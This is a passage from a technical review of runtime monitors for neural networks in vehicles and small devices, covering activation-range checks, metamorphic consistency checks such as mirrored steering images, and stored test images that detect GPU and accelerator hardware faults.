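Each range excludes the lowest 0.0625% and the highest 0.0625% of healthy values. The sixteen tails together cover at most 1% of healthy images, since some images may leave more than one range. Sateesan and Dushku set the ranges with 50,000 healthy inferences in ten classes, or about 5,000 per class, so only about three images lie beyond each limit. Limits based on so few images could easily be inaccurate, but the monitor flagged 1.03% of 8,000 unseen healthy images, close to the 1% target.

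At run time, TERMon uses the ranges for the class the network predicts and raises a flag if any feature falls outside its range. It does not add the deviations together, because seven normal features can hide an abnormal one. On images with severely reduced contrast, the standard deviation of the input alone detected 82.4% at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 27.6% for a Mahalanobis distance over all eight features.

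### Turning ranges into bit patterns

A circuit can check all the ranges at once if it stores them as bit patterns. For example, suppose a feature has whole-number values, and its healthy range is 20 to 50 for cats and 35 to 80 for ships. The circuit compares each live value with four thresholds: 19, 34, 50 and 80. Each comparison gives 1 if the value is greater than the threshold and 0 otherwise. The lower thresholds are one less than the lower limits, and the upper thresholds equal the upper limits, so a value exactly on a limit counts as healthy.

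A value in the cat range is greater than 19, may lie on either side of 34, and is not greater than 50 or 80, so the cat pattern is 1∗00, where ∗ means the bit can be 0 or 1. The ship pattern is 11∗0.

| Live value | Code | Matches cat (1∗00) | Matches ship (11∗0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1000 | Yes | No |
| 42 | 1100 | Yes | Yes |
| 60 | 1110 | No | Yes |

An ordinary register can hold only 0 or 1, so TERMon stores each pattern in two registers. The value register $V$ holds the required bits, and the mask register $M$ marks which positions count. For cats, $V$ is 1000 and $M$ is 1011. A live code $f$ matches if

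$$(f\oplus V)\wedge M=0,$$

where $\oplus$ marks the positions in which two codes differ and $\wedge$ keeps only the positions that count. A value of 60 gives the code 1110, which differs from 1000 in the second and third positions. The mask discards the second but keeps the third, so the code does not match. If the network has called the image a cat, TERMon flags the inference. If it has called the image a ship, the value passes.

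With ten classes, each feature needs 20 thresholds, so the eight features together give a 160-bit code. The circuit compares this code with all ten class patterns at once. The thresholds and patterns take up 720 bytes.

Detection depends heavily on where the thresholds are placed. In an earlier design with equally spaced thresholds, the ranges had to widen to the nearest threshold, and detection of one harmful corruption fell from 66.6% of inferences to 2.0%. With thresholds exactly at the range limits, the circuit's method produced the same result as ordinary numerical range checks on every inference that Sateesan and Dushku tested.

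The prototype circuit runs on a PYNQ-Z2, a small board with a reconfigurable chip. It uses about 7% of the chip's logic cells, 6% of its registers and none of its memory blocks, and its estimated power is 151 milliwatts. A verdict takes two clock cycles, or about 15 nanoseconds at the highest speed the design reached. This excludes the time spent calculating the features, which the prototype does in software on the same processor that runs the network. The prototype therefore does not yet have the isolation from software that is the main argument for monitoring in hardware.

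### Results with corrupted weights

Sateesan and Dushku tested TERMon on a network with about 0.6 million weights that classifies CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 84% accuracy. They flipped randomly chosen bits in the network's 32-bit weights in three separate sequences, testing after 1, 10, 50, 100, 200 and 500 flips in each sequence, which gave 18 corrupted models. They repeated the procedure with 8-bit floating-point weights.

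| Corrupted models | Number | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) | Inferences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, harmless | 8 | At most 0.1 | 1.0–1.1% |
| 32-bit, harmful | 10 | 49.6–73.7 | 66.5–100% |
| 8-bit, harmless | 13 | At most 0.2 | About 1% |
| 8-bit, harmful | 5 | 73.8 | 100% |

The number of bit flips predicted the damage poorly. In one 32-bit sequence, ten flips ruined the network, while in another, 200 flips had no measurable effect. TERMon flagged the damaging changes but not the harmless ones, whereas a hash of the stored weights would reveal every change. This selectivity is useful on a satellite or a remote sensor, where reloading the model is expensive.

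The evidence is weaker than the results suggest. Each sequence kept its earlier flips, so the ten harmful 32-bit models show only five different losses of accuracy. None of the 36 models lost between 0.2 and 49.6 points of accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether TERMon would detect a network that had become 5 or 10 points worse. The five harmful 8-bit models all contained a weight that was no longer a valid number, and their accuracy fell to about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. A simple check for invalid numbers might have caught them without comparing their activity with healthy ranges.

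The researchers also tried weights stored as 8-bit and 4-bit integers, which are common on small devices. Integers have no exponent, and even 500 random bit flips barely affected accuracy. This result is reassuring about random faults in such networks, but it left too few harmful cases to test the monitor.

### Results with single unusual images

TERMon did much worse when the weights were intact and the problem was the input image. It flagged 13.6% of images from SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. The network's answer was wrong for every one of these images, because none belongs to its ten classes.

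The researchers also made adversarial images and tested TERMon on those that fooled the network. It flagged 16.1% of those made with PGD, which adjusts the image in a series of small steps, and 1.3% of those made with FGSM, which takes a single step. Most of the PGD detections depended on having separate ranges for each class. A successful attack changes the predicted class, so TERMon might compare a picture of a cat with the healthy ranges for ships. With one set of ranges for all classes, it flagged only 4.1% of the PGD images.

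TERMon mostly missed common image problems, even at the highest severity. It flagged 76.2% of images with reduced contrast but only 15.3% of those with fog and 4.1% of those with snow. For blur, compression and most kinds of noise, it flagged less than 2.3%. These figures include any altered images that the network still classified correctly, so some of the images TERMon missed may not have needed a flag.

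Corrupted weights are easier to detect than house numbers because a badly corrupted weight can push an activation far beyond anything a healthy network produces, and it does so on image after image. A picture of a house number only makes the network's prediction less certain, as do some difficult but ordinary photographs in the test set. Since the ranges must accept 99% of healthy images, they also accept most house numbers.

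The other cause is repetition, which makes any persistent failure easier to detect. Even the weak signal from house-number images would add up over time, because TERMon would flag about 14 in 100 of them, compared with about one in 100 familiar images.

### Why more features helped little

Measuring more of the network's activity helped little when Sateesan and Dushku tried it. They added the average activation of every channel (a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern across the image) in all three convolutional layers, which raised the number of features from eight to 232. With the Mahalanobis distance and a 1% false-positive rate, detection of house numbers rose only from 4.9% to 5.4%. The extra averages did not separate house numbers from hard photographs any better than the original features did.

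Using more features can also make detection worse. For one heavily corrupted model, the Mahalanobis distance flagged 66.4% of inferences when computed over the eight features, but only 1.3% when computed over the 128 channel averages of the last convolutional layer. The fault barely changed most of these averages, and their ordinary variation hid the larger changes in the few others.

Separate ranges avoid this dilution, but the developers would have no data with which to set the limits. With 232 features, a 1% budget leaves about 0.002% for each end of each range, which is about a tenth of an image in 5,000 healthy images per class.

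Yahiaoui and colleagues found a similar limit with boxes. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, monitoring the last four convolutional layers in addition to the layer before the output raised AUROC from 92.5% to 95.5% for very different images, such as house numbers. For images that resemble the training data, it stayed near 90%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the extra layers lowered AUROC from 79.6% to 76.2% for similar images. Early layers respond to edges and textures, which similar images share, so they add noise without helping to tell the images apart.

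### Stronger detectors at strict false-positive rates

An AUROC of 95% is not comparable with TERMon's results, because AUROC averages over every possible alarm threshold, including many that no vehicle could use. A detector that caught nothing at false-positive rates below 5% and everything above would have an AUROC of 95% but be useless at a 1% false-positive rate. In TERMon, the output entropy reaches an AUROC of 83.6% for house numbers but detects only 2.8% of them at a 1% false-positive rate.

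The other usual measure, FPR95, is confusing because researchers define it in two ways. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, and reports the share of unfamiliar ones it also accepts. At that threshold the detector wrongly flags 5% of familiar images, five times the rate TERMon allows. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a comparison of detectors for systems that learn by trial and error, sets the threshold to catch 95% of anomalies and reports the share of healthy cases that raise an alarm. Several of its detectors had a useful AUROC for some anomalies but did badly on this second version of FPR95.

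*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor for self-driving cars. The monitor uses the activations of a network that finds road users with lidar, a laser scanner, to try to predict when the network has missed one. It reaches an AUROC of 0.704. When set to catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, it also flags 75.9% of the other frames. The network missed something in about 15% of frames, so fewer than one alarm in five would be genuine. Even when set to catch only half of the frames with a missed object, it flags 23.9% of the others.

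Using four consecutive frames helped a little, as the false-alarm rate at 95% detection was 81.8% with a single frame. Adding activations from a later layer made the rate worse, at 82.7%. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as an extra signal that takes little computation and do not claim that it can assure safety by itself. The monitor's task is harder than TERMon's, since a scene with one missed cyclist can look ordinary in every other respect.

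So stronger detectors do better on average, but this evidence does not show that they solve the problem at a 1% false-positive rate. Scoring them at that rate would test this directly. *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (2026), a cosmology competition, takes this approach by counting only detections at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 5%. Developers of vehicle monitors could do the same with little extra work.

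### Assumptions about faults and attackers

TERMon's results hold only if the features that reach the monitor accurately reflect the network's activity. Sateesan and Dushku assume that faults affect only the stored weights, not the arithmetic units, the temporary values or the calculation of the features. They also assume that nobody tampers with the features or switches the monitor off. In the prototype, an intruder who controlled the processor could send the circuit healthy-looking numbers that didn't match the network's actual activity.

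The attacker who makes the adversarial images knows the network's structure and weights but does not use any knowledge of the monitor, so the test favors TERMon. An attacker who knew the eight ranges could search for an image that fools the network while keeping every feature inside them, and the low detection rates suggest that this would often be easy. The bit flips were random, so the experiment does not show how many TERMon would catch if an attacker looked for flips that change the network's answers without producing enormous activations. The researchers leave such attacks, and tests on other networks, to future work.

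### Watching for distribution shift in software

Software monitors can keep more data than a small circuit and compare whole batches of inputs. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework of monitors for distribution shift, which includes data drift. Developers list the system's requirements, identify the inputs, intermediate results and outputs where something could threaten them, and place a monitor at each one. The framework covers fairness and privacy as well as wrong predictions, which a circuit limited to eight fixed features could not do. But software monitors compete with the model for computing time, and Sateesan and Dushku warn that a busy processor can delay them and an intruder can disable them.

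Batches make small shifts easier to detect. If the average brightness of camera images fell by 0.3 standard deviations, no single image would look unusual. But the average of 100 independent images normally varies by only 0.1 standard deviations, so the drop is three times the usual variation and a statistical test will probably detect it. Collecting a batch delays detection, because a camera that takes 30 images a second needs more than three seconds to collect 100. Successive images also resemble each other, so in practice the monitor would have to wait longer or space its samples out.

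*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) measured this effect with the software packages Alibi-Detect and NannyML by switching from one collection of remote-sensing images to another. Detection generally improved as the batches grew, though one statistical test in Alibi-Detect did well even with the smallest batches.

A detected shift, like an unfamiliar image, may be harmless. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) therefore presents a method meant to raise an alarm only when the model's expected error has risen too far above its level before deployment, with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. Such a monitor would ignore a change from dry to wet roads if the camera network still found the pedestrians.

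Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues ran no new experiments, so there are no detection rates for their framework to compare with TERMon's. Their advice applies to both kinds of monitor. They recommend that developers test the monitor itself before release, for example by feeding it artificially altered data that it should flag. After release, they recommend keeping logs, looking for failures the monitor missed, and recalibrating it regularly.

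## Re-running the model on altered copies of live inputs

The right answer for a live input isn't known, so the monitors described so far compare live behaviour with rules or with healthy records. A device can also run the model again on a slightly changed copy of the live image and check whether the two answers are consistent. This usually doesn't require access to the network's internal values.

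A program that computes sines shows the idea. Few people know the sine of 1.234, but mathematics guarantees that

$$\sin(\pi-x)=\sin x,$$

so the program should return the same value for 1.234 and for about 1.908. If the two results differ by more than rounding error, at least one of them is wrong. The equation is a metamorphic relation. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the first input the source input and the altered one the follow-up input. It describes the relation as a necessary property of a correct program. It is not a sufficient one, because a program that returned 0 for every number would also pass.

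### From the test bench to the running program

T. Y. Chen and colleagues introduced metamorphic testing in 1998 to test programs before release. In 2008, Christian Murphy, Kuang Shen and Gail Kaiser of Columbia University proposed checking metamorphic relations while a program runs, in *Using JML Runtime Assertion Checking to Automate Metamorphic Testing*. They wrote the relations as annotations on individual functions.

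*Metamorphic Runtime Checking of Applications without Test Oracles* (Murphy, Kaiser and colleagues, 2014) describes the mature version of this technique. The software intercepts a function call and copies the program's current state into a sandbox, a separate area where the extra run can't disturb live data. It runs the function there on an altered input and compares the result with that of the original call. The main program continues with the original result.

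The researchers inserted 1,772 faults, one at a time, into nine programs, including several classifiers, a search engine and a simulator. The checks caught 90.4% of the faults. Ordinary assertions, conditions on single runs such as "this frequency is never negative", caught 84.5%, and the two methods together caught 95%. The experiment gives no false-alarm rate because it used only inputs on which the original programs had never broken a relation.

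The method can miss a fault that affects the original and altered inputs in the same way. In one such case, the researchers changed a plus sign to a minus sign in a decision-tree program, so that a count of how often a class occurred could become negative. The altered inputs led to the same wrong count, so the relation held, but an assertion caught the fault immediately.

Each check took about 3.5 milliseconds in the Java programs and 0.4 milliseconds in the C programs, mostly to create the sandbox. This adds up when a program calls a function thousands of times. For one short program, the overhead was about tenfold but still totaled well under a second.

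### Mirrored roads and steering angles

A neural network that keeps no memory between images doesn't need a sandbox, which makes it easier to check this way. Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MarMot*, applied the method to lane-keeping networks, which turn a camera image into a steering angle. If a road bends left, its mirror image bends right, so the network should steer by the same amount in the opposite direction. The monitor mirrors each camera image, runs the network on the mirrored copy, and uses the second answer only for the comparison. Its score is

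$$u=|-s-s'|,$$

where $s$ is the steering value for the live image and $s'$ the value for the mirrored one. Suppose the network answers −0.30 (left) for the live image. It should then answer +0.30 for the mirrored one. If it answers +0.12, the score is 0.18.

Even a healthy network is never perfectly symmetrical, so the monitor needs a tolerance. Ayerdi and colleagues combine the scores of the last ten images, with more weight on recent ones, so that a single odd image does not raise an alarm. They set the tolerance 10% above the highest combined score from seven healthy laps. They also try four changes that should leave the steering almost the same: darkening the image, changing its contrast, adding noise and blurring it.

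Their main test vehicle was a small four-wheeled robot, the LeoRover, which drove at up to 0.4 metres per second along a road marked with coloured tape. They recorded its drives on two tracks and ran the monitors on the recordings. The table shows the share of recordings with at least one alarm, for the first and the second track.

| Recordings | Number per track | Mirroring | Darkening |
|---|---|---|---|
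| Healthy laps | 30 and 35 | 0 and 3 laps | None |
| Altered camera images (fog, blur, noise); rover left the road | 52 | 35% and 65% | 15% and 33% |
| Altered surroundings (an obstacle, a covered line); rover left the road | 9 | 44% and 56% | 33% and 33% |
| Badly trained network; rover left the road | 30 | 100% and 100% | 83% and 83% |
| Slightly worse network; rover finished the lap | 30 | 53% and 23% | 23% and 23% |

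These rates count whole recordings, so they look better to a car maker than a rate per inference would. The 35 healthy laps on the second track lasted about 14 minutes in total and produced three false alarms, or roughly one every five minutes.

The monitor did best with badly trained networks partly because it had more time. The rover left the road within about five to seven seconds on average after the researchers altered the camera images, whereas a badly trained network kept it on the road for 20 to 40 seconds. Detection of the altered images got much worse if the vehicle needed one or two seconds to react to an alarm, but even a four-second delay made almost no difference for badly trained networks.

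The researchers made the networks in the fourth row by training them with random labels, noisy images or an unsuitable learning rate. They did not test bit flips or stuck-at faults, so the perfect score does not show that mirroring would detect a damaged memory cell. The last row shows that the monitor also raises alarms for networks that drive slightly worse but stay on the road. A higher limit would have avoided those alarms and still flagged every network that left the road, because all of those scored higher than the ones that stayed on it.

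The best relation also depends on the network. In a driving simulator with Nvidia's DAVE-2 network, mirroring warned of 43% of the road departures caused by faulty networks, while changing the contrast warned of 88%. In bad weather, mirroring caught 54% of the departures. A competing monitor, which learns to reconstruct familiar images and raises an alarm when it reconstructs an image badly, caught all of them. All three methods had false-positive rates of 17% to 20%.

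### Small changes to the input

A monitor can check a model's stability by slightly darkening, blurring or adding noise to an image, since the answer should stay the same after small changes. For a classifier, the monitor can make several copies of an image with small random changes and count how often the label changes.

This works on many adversarial examples because attackers usually change an image as little as possible. The result tends to lie just across the boundary between two classes, and a small random change can push it back. Ordinary images usually lie further from any boundary. *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing* (2018) reports high accuracy with few altered copies. *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2018) reports that this approach had an AUROC of 94%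 to 99% for handwritten digits and 84% to 93% for the small photographs of CIFAR-10, depending on the attack.

Developers have to make the change large enough to affect doubtful answers but small enough not to disrupt a network that is working properly. Ayerdi and colleagues darkened images by 77 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, and confirmed that people could still see the road in them and that the networks could still drive with them.

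### Altered copies of the model

Wang and colleagues leave the image alone and change the network instead. An adversarial image near a boundary should also get a different label if the boundary moves slightly. In their most successful version, they pick a few neurons at random and reverse the sign of their weights. For the CIFAR-10 network this meant about 40 of 7,914 neurons. They keep an altered copy only if it retains at least 90% of the original accuracy. The monitor then runs the live image through many copies and calculates the label-change rate:

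$$\text{label-change rate}=\frac{\text{copies that give a different label}}{\text{copies run}}.$$

On CIFAR-10, the average rate was 5% for images that the original network classified correctly and 22% to 48% for adversarial images, depending on the attack. It was 32% for ordinary images that the network misclassified, so the method can also help find errors not caused by an attack.

After running each copy, the monitor compares how well the results so far fit a rate above the limit and a rate below it. It stops when one fits better by a wide enough margin, so the number of copies varies. On average, it ran 74 copies for the digits and 86 for CIFAR-10.

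| | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial and misclassified images flagged | 96.4% | 90.6% |
| Correctly classified images flagged | 10.3% | 26.0% |

A false-positive rate of 26% would produce almost eight false flags a second from a camera that takes 30 images a second. Wang and colleagues can lower the rate by raising the limit, but their method then catches fewer attacks. The 90.6% is therefore not evidence that the method beats a monitor such as TERMon, which allowed only one false flag in a hundred.

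Altering the model does not clearly work better than altering the input. On CIFAR-10, altering the model gave a higher AUROC for two kinds of attack and a lower one for two others, and the two methods were almost equal on ordinary mistakes. An attacker who knew about either check could also accept a more visible change to the image and push it further past the decision boundary, where small changes to the input or the model would no longer affect the label.

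Ayerdi and colleagues tested two related methods on the rover. One ran ten separately trained networks, and the other ran a single network 16 times with different neurons switched off at random. Both treated disagreement between the answers as a warning. Each caught a third to a half of the cases in which a badly trained network left the road, while mirroring caught them all with one extra inference.

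### Consistent errors

All of these checks measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, and consistent outputs can still be wrong. A lane-keeping network that always steers straight ahead passes the mirror check, because the check expects the steering angle to change sign and zero stays zero. If the network is stuck at any other angle, it fails the mirror check but passes every stability check. The computer board that output "bird" 39 times under a proton beam would probably have output "bird" for a darker copy of each image too. A network that never learned to recognize dogs is likely to miss the dog in both the original street image and its mirrored copy.

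A breach also doesn't show which of the two answers is wrong, so the live answer may be correct. Ayerdi and colleagues reply that if the network should be able to handle the altered image, failing on it is still a sign that the network is unreliable in this situation. That is a reasonable basis for a warning but a weak one for an emergency stop.

### Relations that do not hold for every input

The check also depends on the expected relation between outputs holding for the altered image. Mirroring suits lane keeping with a camera in the middle of the vehicle, but Ayerdi and colleagues point out that it fails for overtaking, which is usually allowed on only one side. Mirroring also makes a speed limit sign unreadable and makes a "no left turn" sign look like "no right turn", so a network that reads signs can violate the relation even when it is working correctly.

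Engineers can handle this by first checking whether the relation applies. *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates* (2026) does so for networks that quickly estimate the best settings for a power grid. It solves both the original and the altered problem with a conventional solver, and evaluates the network only if the solutions confirm that the alteration was valid. A car has no such solver for camera images, so it would need a rougher condition, for example that lane keeping is active and the map shows no signs on this stretch of road. The check would run only when this condition was met.

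Some relations are easier to defend because they follow from what a score measures. *A Metamorphic Artificial Age Score Decision-Support Prototype* (2026) uses six such relations to test formulas that estimate the condition of a drone's propellers from flight logs. For example, if every sign of wear decreases, the wear score must not rise. The relations are used to test the formulas, not to monitor live flights.

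The same method works on language models that customers reach over a network, because it needs only questions and answers. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) uses it to look for invented facts. Suppose a user asks whether a bridge opened before 1900. The monitor could also ask whether it opened in 1900 or later, and two yeses would reveal an error without anyone looking up the date. If the model bases both answers on the same wrong date, they will be consistent and the monitor will miss the error. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Developers need to measure this variation by repeating unaltered questions before they treat an inconsistency as a fault.

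### The cost of extra inferences

If a camera delivers 30 images a second and a network needs 10 milliseconds to process each one, the network is busy for 300 milliseconds of every second and idle for 700. The table shows how much computing time each check adds per second, assuming that altering an image takes another millisecond and that the copies run one after another.

| Check | Extra time per checked image | Every image | One image in ten |
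|---|---|---|---|
| One mirrored copy | 11 ms | 330 ms | 33 ms |
| Ten copies with random noise | 110 ms | 3,300 ms | 330 ms |
| 86 altered models | 860 ms | 25,800 ms | 2,580 ms |

Only the mirrored copy fits into the idle time if the device checks every image, and it raises the processor's load from 30% to 63%. Ten noisy copies fit if the device checks one image in ten. The altered models don't fit in either case, although a processor that can run several copies at once would help. (Other software in the car also needs a share of the idle time.)

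On the LeoRover's onboard computer, mirroring took less than the 100 milliseconds available for each image. Adding noise took 169 milliseconds, which the researchers attribute to inefficient code, and the 16 runs with neurons switched off took 175 milliseconds.

Checking one image in ten takes 90% less computation than checking every image, but the monitor never examines nine out of ten failures that affect only a single image. It also takes longer to find persistent failures. If each check has an independent 20% chance of flagging a faulty network, the first flag comes after five checks on average. That takes about 0.17 seconds when the device checks every image and 1.7 seconds when it checks one in ten. At 20 metres per second, the car travels about 3 metres in the first case and 33 in the second. Smoothing the scores adds to the delay. On the LeoRover, ten consecutive scores cover one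 second, but ten scores from every tenth image would cover ten seconds. After the researchers altered its camera images, the rover stayed on the road for only five to seven seconds on average.

A learned monitor can avoid the second inference. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) predicts collisions from how the parts of a driving system interact over time. In simulated drives with Baidu's Apollo software, the monitor took 2.49 milliseconds to reach a verdict and gave a median warning of 2.8 to 4.2 seconds. The paper compares it with other monitors at a false-positive rate of 5%, which is high for a check on every image. The monitor also has to learn from many simulated drives, including dangerous ones, while the mirror check needed only seven healthy laps to set its limit.

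## Stored test inputs that detect hardware faults

A device can also run an extra inference on a stored test input and compare the output with the golden response, which is the output of a fault-free device. The input never changes, so a different output means that the hardware, the software or the stored model has changed. The board that output "bird" 39 times under a proton beam would have failed this test if the stored input had been a picture of anything else.

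Choosing the inputs is the difficult part, because many hardware faults affect the result only for certain numbers.

### How a faulty multiplier fails silently

Most of the computation in an image network is multiplication. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. A graphics processor (GPU) divides these calculations among many small cores, each with its own multiplier.

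Suppose that one wire in a multiplier's output, the one worth 64, is stuck at 1.

| Pixel × weight | Correct product | Product with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 5 | 35 | 99 |
| 13 × 5 | 65 | 65 |

The second product is still correct because 65 already includes a 64. The first is wrong, but the program doesn't crash, because it only adds the product to a sum. A memory check would pass because the stored weights are intact. Engineers call this silent data corruption. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) defines it as a run that ends normally, with no sign of an error, but gives different outputs from an error-free run.

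Many faults occur deep inside a circuit, where one wire affects several output bits. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports simulations of faults in the logic gates of a production-class GPU, which took more than three million simulator hours. Some faulty results became zero, infinite or invalid numbers. Of the results with flipped bits, only a minority had just one, so experiments that flip one bit at a time represent these faults poorly.

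### Self-test libraries

Some chips have built-in self-test circuits, but these add hardware and usually run only when the device is turning on or off. The usual software alternative is a self-test library, a set of small programs that feed chosen numbers to parts of the processor and check the results. These libraries are common in cars.

Condia, Augusto da Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Using STLs for Effective In-Field Test of GPUs*, wrote 18 test programs for an open-source model of a GPU core, based on an older NVIDIA design. Each program prepares a unit, applies the test inputs, moves the results to memory and checks them there. Because a GPU runs many threads (parallel strands of a program) at once, each thread combines its results into one number, called a signature, and the device compares only the signatures. The programs detected up to 92.6% of the stuck-at faults in the core's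 logic, which Condia and colleagues calculate is enough for ASIL B, the second of four automotive safety levels, without changing the hardware.

The network has to stop while a test program uses the GPU. Engineers can split the programs into pieces that fit into idle moments, but the device still has to load the test's code and data and then switch back. Writing the programs also takes a lot of manual work.

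### Building an image test library

Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023), in *Image Test Libraries for the on-line self-test of functional units in GPUs*, use the deployed network as the test program, which avoids switching to a separate one. The network's weights stay the same after release, so engineers can look for pixel values that expose faults when the GPU multiplies them by those weights. The resulting images form an image test library.

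The researchers used the layout of the Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer whose GPU has 128 cores. One of their two networks was ResNet-20, which classifies colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. The method has four steps:

1. **Map the work to the cores.** Engineers find out which core multiplies which pixel value by which weight. ResNet-20's first layer has 16 filters with 27 weights each, or 432 weights. It applies them at 1,024 positions, which takes 442,368 multiplications, or 3,456 per core.
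2. **Generate revealing values.** A test-generation program analyses the multiplier's circuit. To expose a stuck wire, it needs numbers that should give the wire the opposite value, and the error must then reach the output. The program normally chooses both numbers, but here it must accept the weight and choose only the pixel value. In the example above, with a weight of 5, a pixel value of 7 exposes the wire stuck at 1. If the wire were stuck at 0, a value of 13 would expose it, because the product would be 1 instead of 65.
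3. **Pack the values into images.** Each value must go where the intended core will multiply it by the intended weight. A program places the values one by one in suitable free positions and starts a new image when it finds none.
4. **Run and compare.** The device runs the images between normal inferences and compares the first layer's output with the golden response.

The edges of the image complicate the second step because a filter that overhangs an edge multiplies some of its weights by the zeros that the network adds as padding. Some cores always work at the left or right edge, so they never multiply certain weights by a real pixel. Ruospo and colleagues therefore used only the 144 weights that every core multiplies by real pixels, and these gave 128 useful test values.

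Each of the 128 cores needs all 128 values, so there are 16,384 values to place. A colour image of this size holds 3,072 values, so the library needs at least six images, and the researchers used only six.

Some faults cannot be detected while the weights stay fixed. The test-generation program classified 3.89% of the multiplier's faults as untestable with ResNet-20's weights. In whole-number arithmetic, for example, if every weight in the first layer were even, the last bit of every product would be 0, so no test image could detect that this bit was stuck at 0. The fault would be harmless in that layer, but the same multiplier also computes later layers, where the weights may be odd and the fault could cause errors.

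### Coverage, time and storage

The researchers compared their six images with other sets of six images. The table shows the average share of stuck-at faults that each set detected in the multipliers.

| Six images for ResNet-20 | Fault coverage |
|---|---|
| Image test library | 94.74% |
| Random values | 85.0% |
| Ordinary photographs from CIFAR-10 | 84.6% |
| Checkerboard patterns | 81.3% |

Ordinary photographs detect faults surprisingly well, because even six of them make each multiplier compute thousands of different products. The library still misses only about a third as many faults as the photographs do. Of the 12,510 possible stuck-at faults in the simulated multiplier, the photographs miss about 1,900 and the library misses about 660.

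Running all six images takes 0.35 milliseconds. The live network has to wait during this time, but the device doesn't need to reload any weights. The library takes up 467 kB, and golden responses account for most of it. Each number takes four bytes, so the images need

$$6\times 32\times 32\times 3\times 4 = 73{,}728\ \text{bytes},$$

and the golden responses need

$$6\times 32\times 32\times 16\times 4 = 393{,}216\ \text{bytes}.$$

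The golden responses make up 84% of the 466,944-byte total, because the first layer turns three numbers per pixel into 16. Storing a short signature of each output instead would save almost all of this space. However, the full output can also show which core is faulty, since each core computes a known part of it.

For DenseNet-121, a larger network, eight images reached 95.46% coverage in 0.36 milliseconds and took up 623 kB.

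These coverage figures come from simulation. NVIDIA does not publish its multiplier design, so Ruospo and colleagues simulated 128 copies of an open-source multiplier, arranged as in the Jetson Nano. The real multipliers may have other faults that the test images miss.

The researchers also checked that the errors reach the first layer's output. A faulty multiplier that turns 7 × 5 into 99 has the same effect as a working one that receives 19.8 instead of 7, so they could imitate a fault by altering the pixel values and running the network in ordinary software. They did this for one of the 128 multipliers, and every fault that the earlier simulation had marked as detected changed the layer's output.

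### One image for a very small processor

Perlo (2024), in *Software-based test images for in-field fault detection of hardware accelerators*, adapted the method to X-HEEP, an open-source processor design for very low-power devices. X-HEEP has one core and one multiplier, so Perlo did not need to work out which core does what. The network was an 8-bit version of LeNet-5, a small classifier of handwritten digits.

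A single image of 1,024 bytes, with 21 test values, reached 86.16% coverage. Almost all the remaining faults were untestable. The multiplier handles 32-bit numbers, but the network supplies only 8-bit ones, so the upper 24 bits repeat the sign. Most of these faults probably can't affect the network, though they could affect other programs on the processor.

Perlo also found a use for the pixels that held no test values. He adjusted them until the network gave each of the ten digits a probability of about 10%. With the classes so evenly balanced, even a small error is likely to change the winning digit. Perlo simulated 3,216 faults through the whole network, and 93.22% of them changed the predicted digit. A device could then store a single digit as the golden response. (The 3,216 faults are only about a third of the multiplier's full list, so this figure isn't comparable with the 86.16%.)

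### Four test vectors for a systolic array

Many AI chips use a systolic array instead of separate cores. The array is a grid of small units that hold weights while inputs move across the rows. Each unit multiplies its weights by the inputs, adds the products to the running sum from the unit above, and passes the new sum down the column.

Peltekis, Nicopoulos and Dimitrakopoulos (2025), in *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays*, designed tests for arrays that save space by leaving out zero weights. Each unit receives four inputs but stores at most two weights, along with the position of the input each weight should multiply. A large layer doesn't fit into the array at once, so the chip loads its weights in pieces called tiles and runs four short tests after loading each one.

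In an example column with two units, the upper unit holds the weights 3 (position 2) and −1 (position 4), and the lower unit holds 5 (position 1) and 2 (position 3). The table shows the first three tests.

| Test | Inputs to each unit | Starting sum | Column output | Golden value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 3 − 1 + 5 + 2 = 9 | −9 | 0 |
| 2 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 | −1 − 9 = −10 | 9 | −1 |
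| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 6 − 4 + 5 + 6 = 13 | −13 | 0 |

The chip uses an existing adder to add the golden value to the column output, so a fault-free column gives totals of 0, −1 and 0 in tests 1, 2 and 3. If a fault turns the weight 3 into 7, the total in test 1 is 4. If a fault makes the upper unit multiply the 3 by the input in position 4, tests 1 and 2 still pass because the inputs within each test are all equal. In test 3, however, the column output is 19 instead of 13, so the total is 6.

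Test 2 catches stuck bits in the running sums that test 1 can miss. In binary, every bit of −10 is the opposite of the corresponding bit of 9, and the two tests' sums are opposites in the same way at every unit in the column. Each bit therefore takes both values across the two tests, so a stuck bit makes one of the tests fail.

The fourth test reuses the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 to check the registers that pass inputs from column to column. An extra control signal makes each column select a particular position, so a damaged input causes errors in every fourth column.

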